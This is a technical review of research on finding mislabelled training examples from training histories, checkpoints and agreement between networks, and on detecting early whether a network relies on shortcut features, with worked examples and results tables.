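Under uniform noise, a mislabelled cat is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "dog". Under asymmetric noise, "dog" may be more likely than "ship" for all cats. Under instance-specific noise, a blurred picture of a cat with pointed ears may be more likely to be labelled "fox" than a clear picture of a cat is.

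Researchers had mainly tested their methods on uniform noise. Of the 18 methods that Seedat and colleagues list, five had been tested quantitatively on uniform errors, two on asymmetric errors and one, confident learning, on instance-specific errors. For many of the others, the original papers showed some flagged examples or reported that a classifier improved when these were removed, but didn't measure how many of the flagged examples were mislabelled. Uniform noise is also an easy test, because the errors form no pattern that a network could learn early.

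Seedat and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight kinds of hard example, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, two types of network and three random seeds. The share of hard examples ranged from 10% to 50%, or from 5% to 25% for atypical images and extreme outliers. They scored the methods mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly hard, and recall is the share of hard examples that the method flags. A random ranking's score is about equal to the proportion of hard examples.

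Uniform label errors and extreme outliers were much easier to find than instance-specific errors and atypical images. The best all-round methods were AUM, the confidence maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues, and Data-IQ, a similar method that Seedat and van der Schaar helped to develop. All three track confidence or margins during training. The confidence maps and Data-IQ both rank hard examples by mean confidence, so their results are not independent evidence for each other. GraNd, which measures the size of each example's gradient, did well when there were few hard examples but fell behind simpler methods when there were many. Every method did worse as the share of hard examples approached half.

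Prototypicality, a static method, was among the strongest on instance-specific errors. It measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its labelled class. Seedat and colleagues attribute its success to its ability to match similar classes. They advise against distance-based methods for mislabelling in general, and recommend them mainly when the images themselves have changed.

However, their instance-specific test is simpler than their definition. The tutorial for their software uses a fixed list of confusions, such as 1 to 7 and 3 to 8 for handwritten digits. A carefully written 1 is as likely to be mislabelled as a 7 as an ambiguous 1 is, so the error depends only on the class. Real human errors may be harder to find than these.

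Results on text and tables also suggest that a detection method's performance on uniform noise is a poor guide to its performance on other label errors. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, compared random errors with errors from imperfect labelling rules on 19 datasets. For example, a rule might label every message containing "free" as spam. They used each detection method to remove suspicious examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on test data. The new classifiers usually did worse with rule-made errors. A method's results on the two kinds of noise were not clearly correlated, so the best method for random errors may not be a good choice for rule-made ones.

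The amount of noise differed too. George and colleagues gave 30% of the examples a random label, but in the 15 datasets with only two classes, a random label is right about half the time. So roughly 15% of the labels in those datasets were wrong, compared with an average of about 21% from the rules. This difference may account for some of the extra difficulty, but it doesn't explain why the results on the two kinds of noise were uncorrelated.

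### Histories and static methods on the same images

Srikanth and colleagues compared static methods with one history-based method, TracIn, using CLIP's image network for all of them. TracIn measures how strongly an example changes the network's weights to fit itself. With learning rate η and gradient g at each saved checkpoint,

self-influence = Σ η ‖g‖², summed over the checkpoints

A mislabelled image tends to have large self-influence because the other images do not help the network fit its label. Srikanth and colleagues used five evenly spaced checkpoints and only the last layer's gradients.

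The tests used four types of label error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Random" errors are uniform. "Paired" errors move all of a class's altered labels to one other class. "Look-alike" errors use the wrong class to which a network trained on clean labels gives the highest probability. "Human" errors come from single annotators, who were wrong on 17% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. The table gives F1 scores.

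| Dataset and errors | Zero-shot | SimiFeat | Confident learning | SEMD | TracIn (history) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random, 60% | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, paired, 30% | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, look-alike, 10% | 0.630 | 0.801 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, human, 17% | 0.770 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.866 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 60% | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.732 | 0.898 | 0.908 |
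| CIFAR-100, paired, 30% | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.753 | 0.851 | 0.715 |
| CIFAR-100, look-alike, 10% | 0.328 | 0.498 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100, human, 40% | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| GPU hours | 0.1 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 10 |

TracIn scored highest in four of the eight tests, and a static method scored highest in the other four. Most differences between TracIn and the best static method were small. The clearest exception was paired errors on CIFAR-100, where the static method SEMD led by 0.136. TracIn's largest lead was 0.038, on look-alike errors in CIFAR-100.

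TracIn's results relied partly on information from outside the training history. TracIn only ranks examples, so Srikanth and colleagues flagged as many as confident learning had estimated to be wrong. This cut-off was close to the best possible one, and TracIn's F1 score dropped sharply when they moved far from it. They also used clean validation labels to decide when to stop training the networks, which helps prevent memorisation, but many engineers don't have such labels.

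Confident learning's low scores on random errors are also less informative than they look. With 60% of the labels wrong, its F1 scores of 0.765 and 0.732 were close to the 0.75 that flagging every image would give. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the networks overfitted the noisy labels. SEMD also uses confident learning, but on a linear classifier with fixed CLIP features, and it scored 0.971 and 0.898. Using a base model less prone to memorisation therefore made far more difference here than choosing between a training history and a finished model.

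The pretrained features probably explain most of SimiFeat's success as well. Across the eight tests, its F1 score averaged about 0.064 higher than that of zero-shot classification, which uses the same image network without any neighbours. Most of that lead came from look-alike errors. Repeating the vote on altered copies raised SimiFeat's score by more than 0.065 in every test, while the same technique added less than 0.03 for confident learning, TracIn and SEMD. When look-alike errors reached 60% of the dataset, zero-shot classification did best because it doesn't use the noisy labels.

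Srikanth and colleagues also cleaned two real datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of satellite and aerial images of sites that emit methane. They used only SEMD, so this experiment did not test training histories. Cleaning helped mostly when the training set was small. With 5% of the data, removing suspicious labels raised the AUROC for recognising landfills by 6.05 percentage points and for an enlarged heart by 3.27, but lowered it for fluid in the lungs by 0.46. With more data, the AUROC changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

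These scores date from 2023 and depend on the pretrained network used then. A stronger network would probably help the static methods that use its features, and it might help TracIn too.

### All the checkpoints or only the last?

In the most direct comparison, *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) scored the same video frames with every checkpoint of a training run and with the last checkpoint alone. They trained a network for 200 epochs to recognise the stages of a task, such as the seven phases of a gallbladder operation, and saved it after every epoch. They averaged each frame's loss over the 200 checkpoints.

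Unlike in the experiments above, the frames being checked were not in the training data, so the network could not memorise their labels. The history therefore shows how well each label agrees with what the network has learned from other videos.

Alwis and colleagues labelled parts of ten test videos from Cholec80, the surgical dataset, with the wrong phase. In ten others, they swapped two neighbouring phases, which puts plausible frames in an implausible order. They also used EgoPER, a dataset of head-mounted camera videos of people preparing food. The table gives AUROC.

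| Test | Last checkpoint | Every 10th | Every 5th | Every 2nd | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, wrong phase | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.920 |
| Surgery, swapped phases | 0.446 | 0.523 | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.785 |
| Quesadilla | 0.458 | 0.471 | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Oatmeal | 0.401 | 0.429 | 0.564 | 0.628 | 0.671 |
| Pinwheel sandwich | 0.459 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
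| Coffee | 0.423 | 0.440 | 0.508 | 0.557 | 0.596 |
| Tea | 0.491 | 0.555 | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.702 |

Averaging over all the checkpoints found wrong labels better than using the last checkpoint alone in all seven tests, often by a wide margin. But the last checkpoint was a weak baseline. Its AUROC was below 0.5 in six of the tests, which means that frames with wrong labels tended to have a lower loss than frames with right ones. Reversing its ranking for the oatmeal videos would have raised its AUROC from 0.401 to 0.599.

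One likely reason is that the network had trained for too long. In several of the food tasks, the loss on unseen videos stayed high or rose after the early epochs while the loss on the training videos fell. Engineers who want a single checkpoint normally choose one with a low validation loss, but Alwis and colleagues did not include such a checkpoint in the comparison. They also smoothed the averaged loss over neighbouring frames but don't say whether they did the same for the last checkpoint's loss.

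The base model mattered about as much as the history. With a fixed feature extractor, the average over all 200 checkpoints had an AUROC of 0.462 on the quesadilla videos, almost the same as the 0.458 from the last checkpoint of the better-adapted network. On wrong phases in surgery, a network that looked at each frame separately reached 0.984, and one that also used the surrounding frames reached 0.920. On swapped phases, the single-frame network did worse than the other, 0.481 to 0.785, because each frame looks normal on its own.

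### Is the gain from time or from averaging?

Averaging over checkpoints can help for two reasons. Early checkpoints may contain information that later training erases, which would be a benefit of using the training history. Or each checkpoint may give a noisy estimate of the same thing, in which case averaging estimates from many finished networks would also help.

George and colleagues' framework makes the difference clear. They describe a detector by four choices: the base model, the quantity measured on it, the set of models to measure, and the way of combining the measurements. AUM, for example, uses a neural network, measures the margin at successive stages of training, and adds up the results. To isolate the value of time, researchers would keep the other three choices fixed and compare three sets of models:

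1. one well-chosen checkpoint
2. several finished networks trained from different random starting weights
3. the same number of checkpoints from one training run

If the third set beat both of the others, the course of training would have helped beyond the effect of averaging. None of these four studies reports this comparison. Seedat and colleagues' 13 methods measure different quantities and don't include a direct pair, such as mean confidence and final confidence from the same run. Srikanth and colleagues compare TracIn with methods that measure something else. Alwis and colleagues come closest, but they don't include a group of finished networks, and their single checkpoint is poor.

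Using only every second checkpoint lowered the AUROC for swapped phases from 0.785 to 0.708, even though those checkpoints still cover the whole of training and should preserve any gradual change in the loss. Alwis and colleagues think that ordering errors show up only at some checkpoints, so dense sampling matters. Another explanation is that much of the gain comes from averaging out large fluctuations in the loss between epochs. Like mean confidence, the average loss ignores whether the loss was rising or falling.

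Clean labels may be another source of gain. George and colleagues tuned their detectors and classifiers using either a clean validation set or one as noisy as the training data. With the clean set, removing suspicious examples usually improved the final classifier. With the noisy set, it gave no improvement over training on everything, and the tuned detectors mostly removed nothing. The noisy set's errors resemble those in the training data, so a classifier that reproduces them scores better. George and colleagues ask why an engineer with clean labels would use them only for tuning instead of training the classifier on them.

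The tests covered both history-based and static detectors, and none clearly outperformed the rest. Detectors tended to work better on datasets that their base model could classify well. Most removed too many examples from rare classes. A detector's AUROC only mildly predicted how good the final classifier would be.

### What each method costs

Recording a history adds little overhead if engineers are training the network anyway. One confidence value for each of 50,000 images over 200 epochs takes about 40 megabytes. Without such a record, they have to train the network again, whereas some static methods need only a single pass of the data through a finished or pretrained network.

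Static methods do not always take less compute. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests, confident learning took 40 GPU hours because of its repeated training, four times as long as TracIn. SEMD and SimiFeat took 2 hours, and zero-shot classification took about 6 minutes. Training for the video method took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU, and each video then has to pass through all 200 saved networks. The method also works only on videos outside the training set, so checking a whole dataset means dividing it into parts and repeating the training for each part. Using every tenth checkpoint cuts the number of passes from 200 to 20. For wrong phases in surgery, this lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.857, but for swapped phases it left the detector close to chance.

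## What does agreement between networks show during training?

Most of the histories above come from a single network. Engineers can also train several networks on the same data and record how often their predictions match after each epoch. The networks start from different random weights and receive the images in different orders, so whatever they all learn at about the same time probably comes from the data rather than from chance.

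Training on the other cats pushes every network towards predicting "cat" for the cat mislabelled "dog". Each network memorises the wrong label at a time that depends on its own weights, so the networks don't all move towards "dog" together.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall reported in 2020 that networks learn the images in a clean dataset in nearly the same order. At any epoch, either almost all of the networks classify a given image correctly or almost none do. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, extended this work to wrong labels. They counted how many networks had fitted each label and compared the counts with those expected if the networks succeeded independently at the same average rate. The counts for correct labels were far from this pattern, but those for wrong labels were much closer to it, so each network memorises wrong labels on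 a nearly independent schedule.

### Agreement at three epochs

Suppose three networks train on four photographs, two of them mislabelled. The table lists the three predictions for each photograph.

| Photograph and label | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, labelled "cat" | cat, cat, cat | cat, cat, cat | cat, cat, cat |
| Ship, labelled "ship" | ship, ship, ship | ship, ship, ship | ship, ship, ship |
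| Cat, labelled "dog" | cat, cat, cat | dog, dog, cat | dog, dog, dog |
| Ship, labelled "frog" | ship, ship, ship | ship, frog, truck | frog, frog, frog |
| Agreement | 12/12 = 1.00 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

Three networks form three pairs, so four photographs give twelve comparisons. At epoch 5, all twelve match because no network has memorised anything yet. At epoch 20, all three pairs match on each correctly labelled photograph, but only one pair matches on the mislabelled cat and none on the mislabelled ship. At epoch 100, all twelve match again because every network has memorised everything, so the last checkpoint alone would not show the difference between correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs.

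### A theorem about overfitting

A network overfits when its error on the training data falls while its error on new data rises. Shwartz and colleagues offer a proof that agreement falls at the same time, for linear regression, where each model is just a list of weights w that multiply the inputs. They measure disagreement as the variance of the models' errors on test data. Write gᵢ for the gradient of model i's loss on the training data and hᵢ for its gradient on the test data. With learning rate μ, one step changes the disagreement by about

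2μ [(average g) · (average h) − average of (gᵢ · hᵢ)]

A model overfits when gᵢ · hᵢ is negative, because the step that lowers its training loss also raises its test loss. If every model overfits, the second term increases disagreement. The proof drops the first term on the grounds that the average training gradient is close to zero. This assumes that the models share a training set, the learning rate is very small, training has lasted long enough for the starting weights to stop mattering, and there are many models.

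But after that much training, each model's own gradient is also close to zero, so the dropped term isn't necessarily smaller than the one that remains. As a counterexample, take a model with a single weight, whose best value is 1.0 for the training data and 0.5 for the test data. Three copies start with weights of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and each training step moves them a tenth of the remaining distance to 1.0. After ten steps the weights are 0.58, 0.65 and 0.72, and after twenty they are 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90. All three models are overfitting, yet they are moving closer together. The theorem therefore can't hold in general, and the case for using agreement as a warning depends on experiments with deep networks, which have many different ways to fit the same training data.

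In those experiments, Shwartz and colleagues measured agreement with a bimodality index:

index = √(share of images for which every network predicts the assigned label) + √(share for which none does)

The index for the table above is 1.41, 0.71 and 1.00. For ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors, the index rose while the networks learned the correctly labelled images and fell once they were mainly memorising wrong labels. In tests with other datasets and types of noise, the index also fell when test accuracy fell. The relation between the index and test accuracy disappeared when the networks did not overfit.

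### A score for each example

To find individual wrong labels, Shwartz and colleagues average over both networks and epochs. Let aᵢₑ be 1 if network i predicts the assigned label after epoch e, and 0 otherwise. For N networks and E epochs,

ensemble learning pace (ELP) = (1/(N × E)) Σᵢ Σₑ aᵢₑ

In the table, both correctly labelled photographs score 1, the mislabelled cat scores 0.56, and the mislabelled ship scores 0.44. The DisagreeNet detector fits two overlapping curves to the scores of the whole dataset and flags as mislabelled every example that scores below the point where the curves cross. It needs neither clean labels nor an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

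The ELP detector estimates how late networks learn a label. Despite its name, it does not measure how much the networks disagree. A label that three networks all learn at epoch 30 of 100 gets the same score as one they learn at epochs 10, 30 and 50. Using several networks makes the estimate steadier, because if one fits a wrong label early by luck, the others will probably fit it later.

The F1 scores below are consistent with this interpretation. "Paired" errors again replace each class with one specific other class. The last column gives the F1 score for flagging every image.

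| Dataset and errors | 1 network | 2 | 4 | 10 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random, 10% | 0.605 | 0.770 | 0.906 | 0.936 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10, random, 40% | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 10% | 0.225 | 0.855 | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10, paired, 10% | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.631 | 0.814 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10, paired, 40% | 0.739 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.812 | 0.571 |
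| CIFAR-100, paired, 40% | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.620 | 0.571 |

Extra networks helped most when errors were rare, and a single network was enough on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors. The increase from 0.225 to 0.855 on CIFAR-100 probably came more from a better cut-off than from a better ranking, since 0.225 is close to the score from flagging everything.

Shwartz and colleagues also removed the flagged images and trained a new classifier on the rest. With 20% random errors on CIFAR-100, this classifier reached 77.3% accuracy, against 65.5% for AUM. However, they took the AUM figure from its original paper. In their own set-up, removing images at random also gave 65.5%, so a stronger classifier may explain much of the gap.

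DisagreeNet gave mixed results on datasets with real labelling errors. It estimated that 7.8% of the labels were wrong in Animal10N, a set of images of easily confused animals, close to the presumed 8%. For Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images, it estimated 17%, compared with 38% in earlier work. The networks hardly overfitted on Clothing1M, which leaves this kind of detector little to measure.

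### Votes from every epoch

The same group then used agreement to correct predictions on new images in *United We Stand* (Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall, 2023). Their rule, Max Agreement Prediction (MAP), counts each network's prediction after each epoch as one vote and chooses the class with the most votes overall. A wrong prediction caused by overfitting tends to appear late in training and to vary between networks, so it gets fewer votes than a right one that most networks made for many epochs.

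The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for ensembles of five networks. The middle columns use only the finished networks.

| Training data | One network | Majority vote | Average probability | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random, 40% | 67.7 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random, 60% | 43.5 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 40% | 51.1 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100, paired, 40% | 47.5 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
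| Clothing1M | 65.1 | 66.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Animal10N | 86.0 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 87.4 |

Stern and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether histories help because of time or because of averaging. They enlarged the majority-vote ensemble until adding more finished networks no longer helped. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, the ensemble reached 84.2% accuracy, while MAP reached 90.0% with five networks, so averaging finished networks did not make up for leaving out the earlier checkpoints. MAP also often beat the ensemble at its best single epoch. On CIFAR-100, MAP's advantage was small or absent. The enlarged ensemble scored 77.3% at 20% noise, against 76.6% for MAP, and 69.1% at 40% noise, against 70.1%. These scores measure predictions for new images, so they don't settle whether time helps in finding wrong labels.

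### One network and its earlier checkpoints

A network can also be compared with itself. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, use this comparison to decide when to stop training. Their method, Label Wave, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, count the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last k epochs to smooth it.
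3. Save the model whenever the average reaches a new low.
4. If a set number of epochs pass without a new low, stop and restore the saved model.

The count divided by the number of images is 1 minus the agreement between consecutive checkpoints. It uses no labels, clean or noisy.

Yuan and colleagues developed the rule on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors. The network's predictions first became more stable as it learned shared patterns, then less stable when it began to fit wrong labels, and more stable again as it memorised the dataset. The unstable phase also affected correctly labelled images. After it began, the network failed to classify more than half of them correctly for eight epochs in a row.

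Across the datasets, architectures and types of noise tested, Label Wave chose an epoch whose test accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. With 80% random errors on CIFAR-10, it reached 37.1%, against a best of 37.5%. The complexity peak described earlier failed at that noise rate, though on a different dataset. The smallest differences may be unreliable, because in two results Label Wave's reported accuracy is higher than the stated maximum for the whole run, which is impossible.

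The usual alternative to Label Wave is to hold back some images and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, this gave 80.3% accuracy with 5% of the images held back and 77.4% with 30%, while Label Wave gave 81.6%. Most of Label Wave's lead over validation with larger held-out sets seems to come from training on more images. When Label Wave also trained on only 80% of the images, it reached about 79.5%, compared with 78.9% for validation on the other 20%.

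Yuan and colleagues warn that the method does not apply when there is little or no label noise, or when other techniques prevent memorisation, because the unstable phase may never occur. They also say early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. An engineer who doesn't know the noise level must still decide whether a small rise in the count is meaningful.

### Memorising, or losing a solution

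A network can do badly on new data late in training for reasons other than memorisation. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (Ma, 2026) studied small networks that read a string of bits and output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Later positions are harder because the answer depends on more bits.

With 64 training strings, all 100 runs fitted the training data perfectly, but their accuracy at the last four positions of unseen strings was 50.0%, which is chance. With 1,280 training strings, each of 16 runs got at least 80% of all possible strings completely right, first doing so between epochs 65 and 337. All 16 later fell below 50%, then climbed back above 80% at least once. Ma calls the fall "retreat".

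A late checkpoint with poor accuracy could come from a run that never found the solution or from one that found it and then retreated. The run's history shows which happened, and so whether there is a good earlier checkpoint to restore. Lowering the learning rate after a run first succeeded made retreat less common. In 84 matched pairs of runs, 56 runs retreated with a constant learning rate and 29 with a falling one.

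Ma expresses each prediction as a number from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the answer and the size gives the certainty, and then computes

truth alignment = average of (prediction × true answer)

certainty = average of (prediction²)

cross-run agreement = average of (one run's prediction × another run's prediction)

In two memorising runs followed from epoch 201 to 350, certainty exceeded truth alignment by more than 0.05 in 98% of the measurements. In the runs that lost a solution, certainty and truth alignment were within 0.05 at 94% of the checkpoints with accuracy below 50%. With the true answers, one checkpoint would therefore usually have been enough to distinguish memorising from losing a solution, but it would not have shown that a run had earlier solved the task.

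Comparing runs helps show what each one learned. At the last four positions, the memorising runs had a certainty of 0.985 but a cross-run agreement of only 0.235, so they were confidently giving different answers. Over all positions, the gap between certainty and cross-run agreement was 0.505 for these runs and 0.111 for runs in retreat with 1,280 strings. It was about a tenth of that for runs that had recovered, which had converged on nearly the same function.

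This evidence comes from one small task with known answers. Ma also selected the runs for the cross-run comparison by their histories, and the 269 runs in retreat came from a total of 1,200. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, kept its accuracy after learning the same task.

### The cost of several networks

Training ten networks takes ten times the computation of training one, although they can train in parallel. DisagreeNet stores only one bit per image, network and epoch, which comes to 12.5 megabytes for 50,000 images, ten networks and 200 epochs. MAP takes more computation to use because it runs saved checkpoints on every new image. Five networks with 200 checkpoints each would mean 1,000 predictions per image, but Stern and colleagues found that a few evenly spaced checkpoints from each network gave almost the same accuracy. Label Wave needs one training run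 and the previous epoch's predictions.

### Agreement on a shortcut

Suppose five networks train on chest X-rays in which pacemaker wires usually accompany illness. Because many images share this pattern, all five networks may learn it early and agree from then on. Their predictions would be stable between epochs, and labels that fit the shortcut would have high ELP scores. Starting from new random weights would not help, because the wires would still predict illness in the training data.

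None of these four studies tested a shortcut of this kind, but paired label errors come close because they also form a pattern that networks can share. On CIFAR-100 with 40% paired errors, DisagreeNet scored 0.620, barely above the 0.571 for flagging everything. Voting also cannot correct a wrong prediction shared by a majority of networks, and Stern and colleagues found that such predictions made up more of the errors on CIFAR-100 than on easier data. With 40% paired errors, MAP's accuracy also declined late in training.

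In Ma's classification, this case is "systematic error", in which certainty and cross-run agreement are both near 1 but truth alignment is low. Distinguishing it from a correct solution requires the true answers. A more useful comparison for the X-rays would include a network trained on images from a hospital where wires and illness aren't correlated, since its disagreements with the others could help identify the images where the prediction depends on the wires.

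## Can early training reveal that a network relies on a shortcut?

The chest X-rays with pacemaker wires are correctly labelled, and the wires make them easy to classify. The loss on these images therefore falls early and stays low, as it does for any well-learned example. Most detectors for wrong labels flag examples that are learned late, so they will miss these images.

Such detectors may also flag images that an engineer should keep. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays of ill patients, 900 of them with wires, and 1,000 of healthy people, 100 of them with wires. Early in training, a network that relies on wires classifies 1,800 images correctly. It gets the other 200 wrong until it learns something else or memorises them, so their loss histories look like those of labelling errors. If an engineer deletes them, wires will predict illness perfectly in the remaining data.

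Methods for reducing shortcuts train more on the examples that a network learns late. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, finds the examples it misclassifies, and then trains a second network on a dataset in which those examples appear more often. Repeating a late-learned example makes sense if its label is correct, but there is reason to delete it if it is mislabelled.

### Why networks learn the easy cue first

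Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed how a two-layer network learns an intended feature and a shortcut at the same time. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. After t steps, the influence of each feature on the output for a class is roughly proportional to

intended feature: t × (share of all examples that belong to the class) × (strength of the feature)²

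shortcut: t × (share of all examples that belong to the class and have the shortcut − share that have it but belong to the other class) × (strength of the shortcut)²

Strength here means the size of the feature in the input. For the ill patients above, the first share is 0.5 and the difference for the wires is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. If the wires are twice as strong as the signs of disease, their influence is 0.4 × 2² = 1.6, compared with 0.5 for the signs of disease, or about three times as large.

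When a network relies on a shortcut, its outputs for images with and without the shortcut start to differ within the first few epochs. Yang and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit had the same colour. Up to epoch 2, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour. Their method, SPARE, clusters the examples in each class by the network's early outputs, then samples more often from the small clusters during training.

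Learning a shortcut first would do little harm if the network later learned the intended feature equally well. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut can prevent this. Each input in their task is a list of d values, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match (the XOR function). Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the exceptions, which make up a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are random.

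The proof follows the weights through two main phases. At first, the weights for XOR and for the shortcut both grow geometrically, but the shortcut's weight also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. It soon dominates the output. The network then has a large positive margin on the majority of examples, and an example's influence on the next update is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^margin)

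The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. The majority examples also contain the XOR pattern, but the network now learns almost nothing from them because it already classifies them correctly by a large margin.

As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even after enough training that the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. The average accuracy would look excellent because the exceptions are rare. The proof requires them to be rare, since λ has to shrink towards zero as d increases.

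With a larger λ the outcome changes. In simulations with d = 100, several neurons started to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still kept the shortcut, in a separate set of neurons. For a simplified network with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when XOR overtakes the shortcut:

time = ln(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ) / λ)

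Here, s is the initial strength of the XOR feature, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If s is 0.01, the time is about 12.6 when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 59 when 1% are, so the intended feature takes almost five times as long when exceptions are ten times rarer.

The network relies on the shortcut early in training whether or not it later learns XOR, so early reliance is better evidence about the network at that stage than about the finished one.

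Since large margins slow the learning of the intended feature, one remedy is to penalise them. A method known as SD adds a penalty to the usual loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and an output f, the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−yf)) + (c/2) f²

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that this does not always remove the bias. They analyse linear networks on data that form clusters, where the large clusters share the shortcut and the small ones contain the exceptions. As the penalty c increases, the balance between features approaches the balance that training with squared error would give, and squared error also favours the shortcut. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular and all at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the weight on a cluster's feature is

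π / (v + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With almost no variance, both weights would be close to 1. In this model the imbalance comes from the scatter within clusters and their unequal sizes, neither of which a margin penalty changes. The proof covers only linear networks, although a small non-linear network behaved in the same way on a two-dimensional example.

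### Prediction depth

If networks learn easy cues first, one might also expect them to need few layers to use them. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced a way to measure this, called prediction depth:

1. Pass the training images through the network and save each image's representation, the list of numbers that comes out of each layer. Include the raw input and the final output.
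2. Take the image to be examined. At each layer, find the 30 training images with the most similar representations and take a vote among their labels.
3. Compare these votes with the network's final prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches it.

In this invented example, the network has four layers between its input and its output.

| Image | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Output | Depth |
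|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 |
| Cat in poor light | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | 3 |
| Cat with a memorised label "dog" | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | 5 |

The vote for the cat in poor light is correct at layer 1 but later changes, so its depth is 3. A histogram of all the images' depths shows how much of the dataset the network can handle in its first few layers.

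Baldock and colleagues tested the measure on four image datasets, training 250 networks on each for some experiments. Mislabelled and visually confusing images had large depths. Images with small depths tended to be learned earlier in training. Each image's depth was also similar across networks with different random starting weights.

Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with small depths were more likely to be correct. They measured accuracy on held-out images from the same datasets, where any shortcut would still work, so this finding doesn't rule out using small depths as a warning.

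### Harmful and benign shortcuts

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to look for shortcuts during training. They start from the observation that a misleading cue does no damage if the network ignores it. Let Ψ be the difficulty of predicting the label for a particular network. A cue is harmful if

Ψ(original training data) < Ψ(training data in which the cue no longer goes with the label)

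and benign otherwise. A cue is therefore harmful only in relation to a network. Suppose that even digits have a white patch in the left corner and odd digits have one in the right corner. The patch is harmful to a network that is sensitive to position, but not to one that processes each part of the image separately and discards its location.

To test this, Murali and colleagues joined pairs of images, one above the other. The lower image was the intended feature and the upper one was a cue that matched the label perfectly in training. They then blanked out the upper image to measure how well the network could use the lower one alone. The table gives average accuracy over four runs, with each source's average prediction depth in brackets. There were two classes, so chance is 50%.

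| Cue | Intended feature | Accuracy with both | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 100.0% | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 100.0% | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 100.0% | 68.8% |

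The networks ignored the cue when it was harder than the intended feature. When the cue was much easier, they reached nearly perfect accuracy on data with the cue but learned nothing useful about the intended feature. In the last row, where the depths are close, results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Murali and colleagues suggest that when two features are about equally easy, the random starting weights determine which one the network learns.

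### What the depth histograms showed

The next experiment put a white patch on images of Japanese characters, in a different place for each of ten classes. The average depth fell from 5.25 without the patch to 1.06 with it. The network trained with the patch scored about 8% on the original images, slightly below chance, compared with about 98% for one trained without it.

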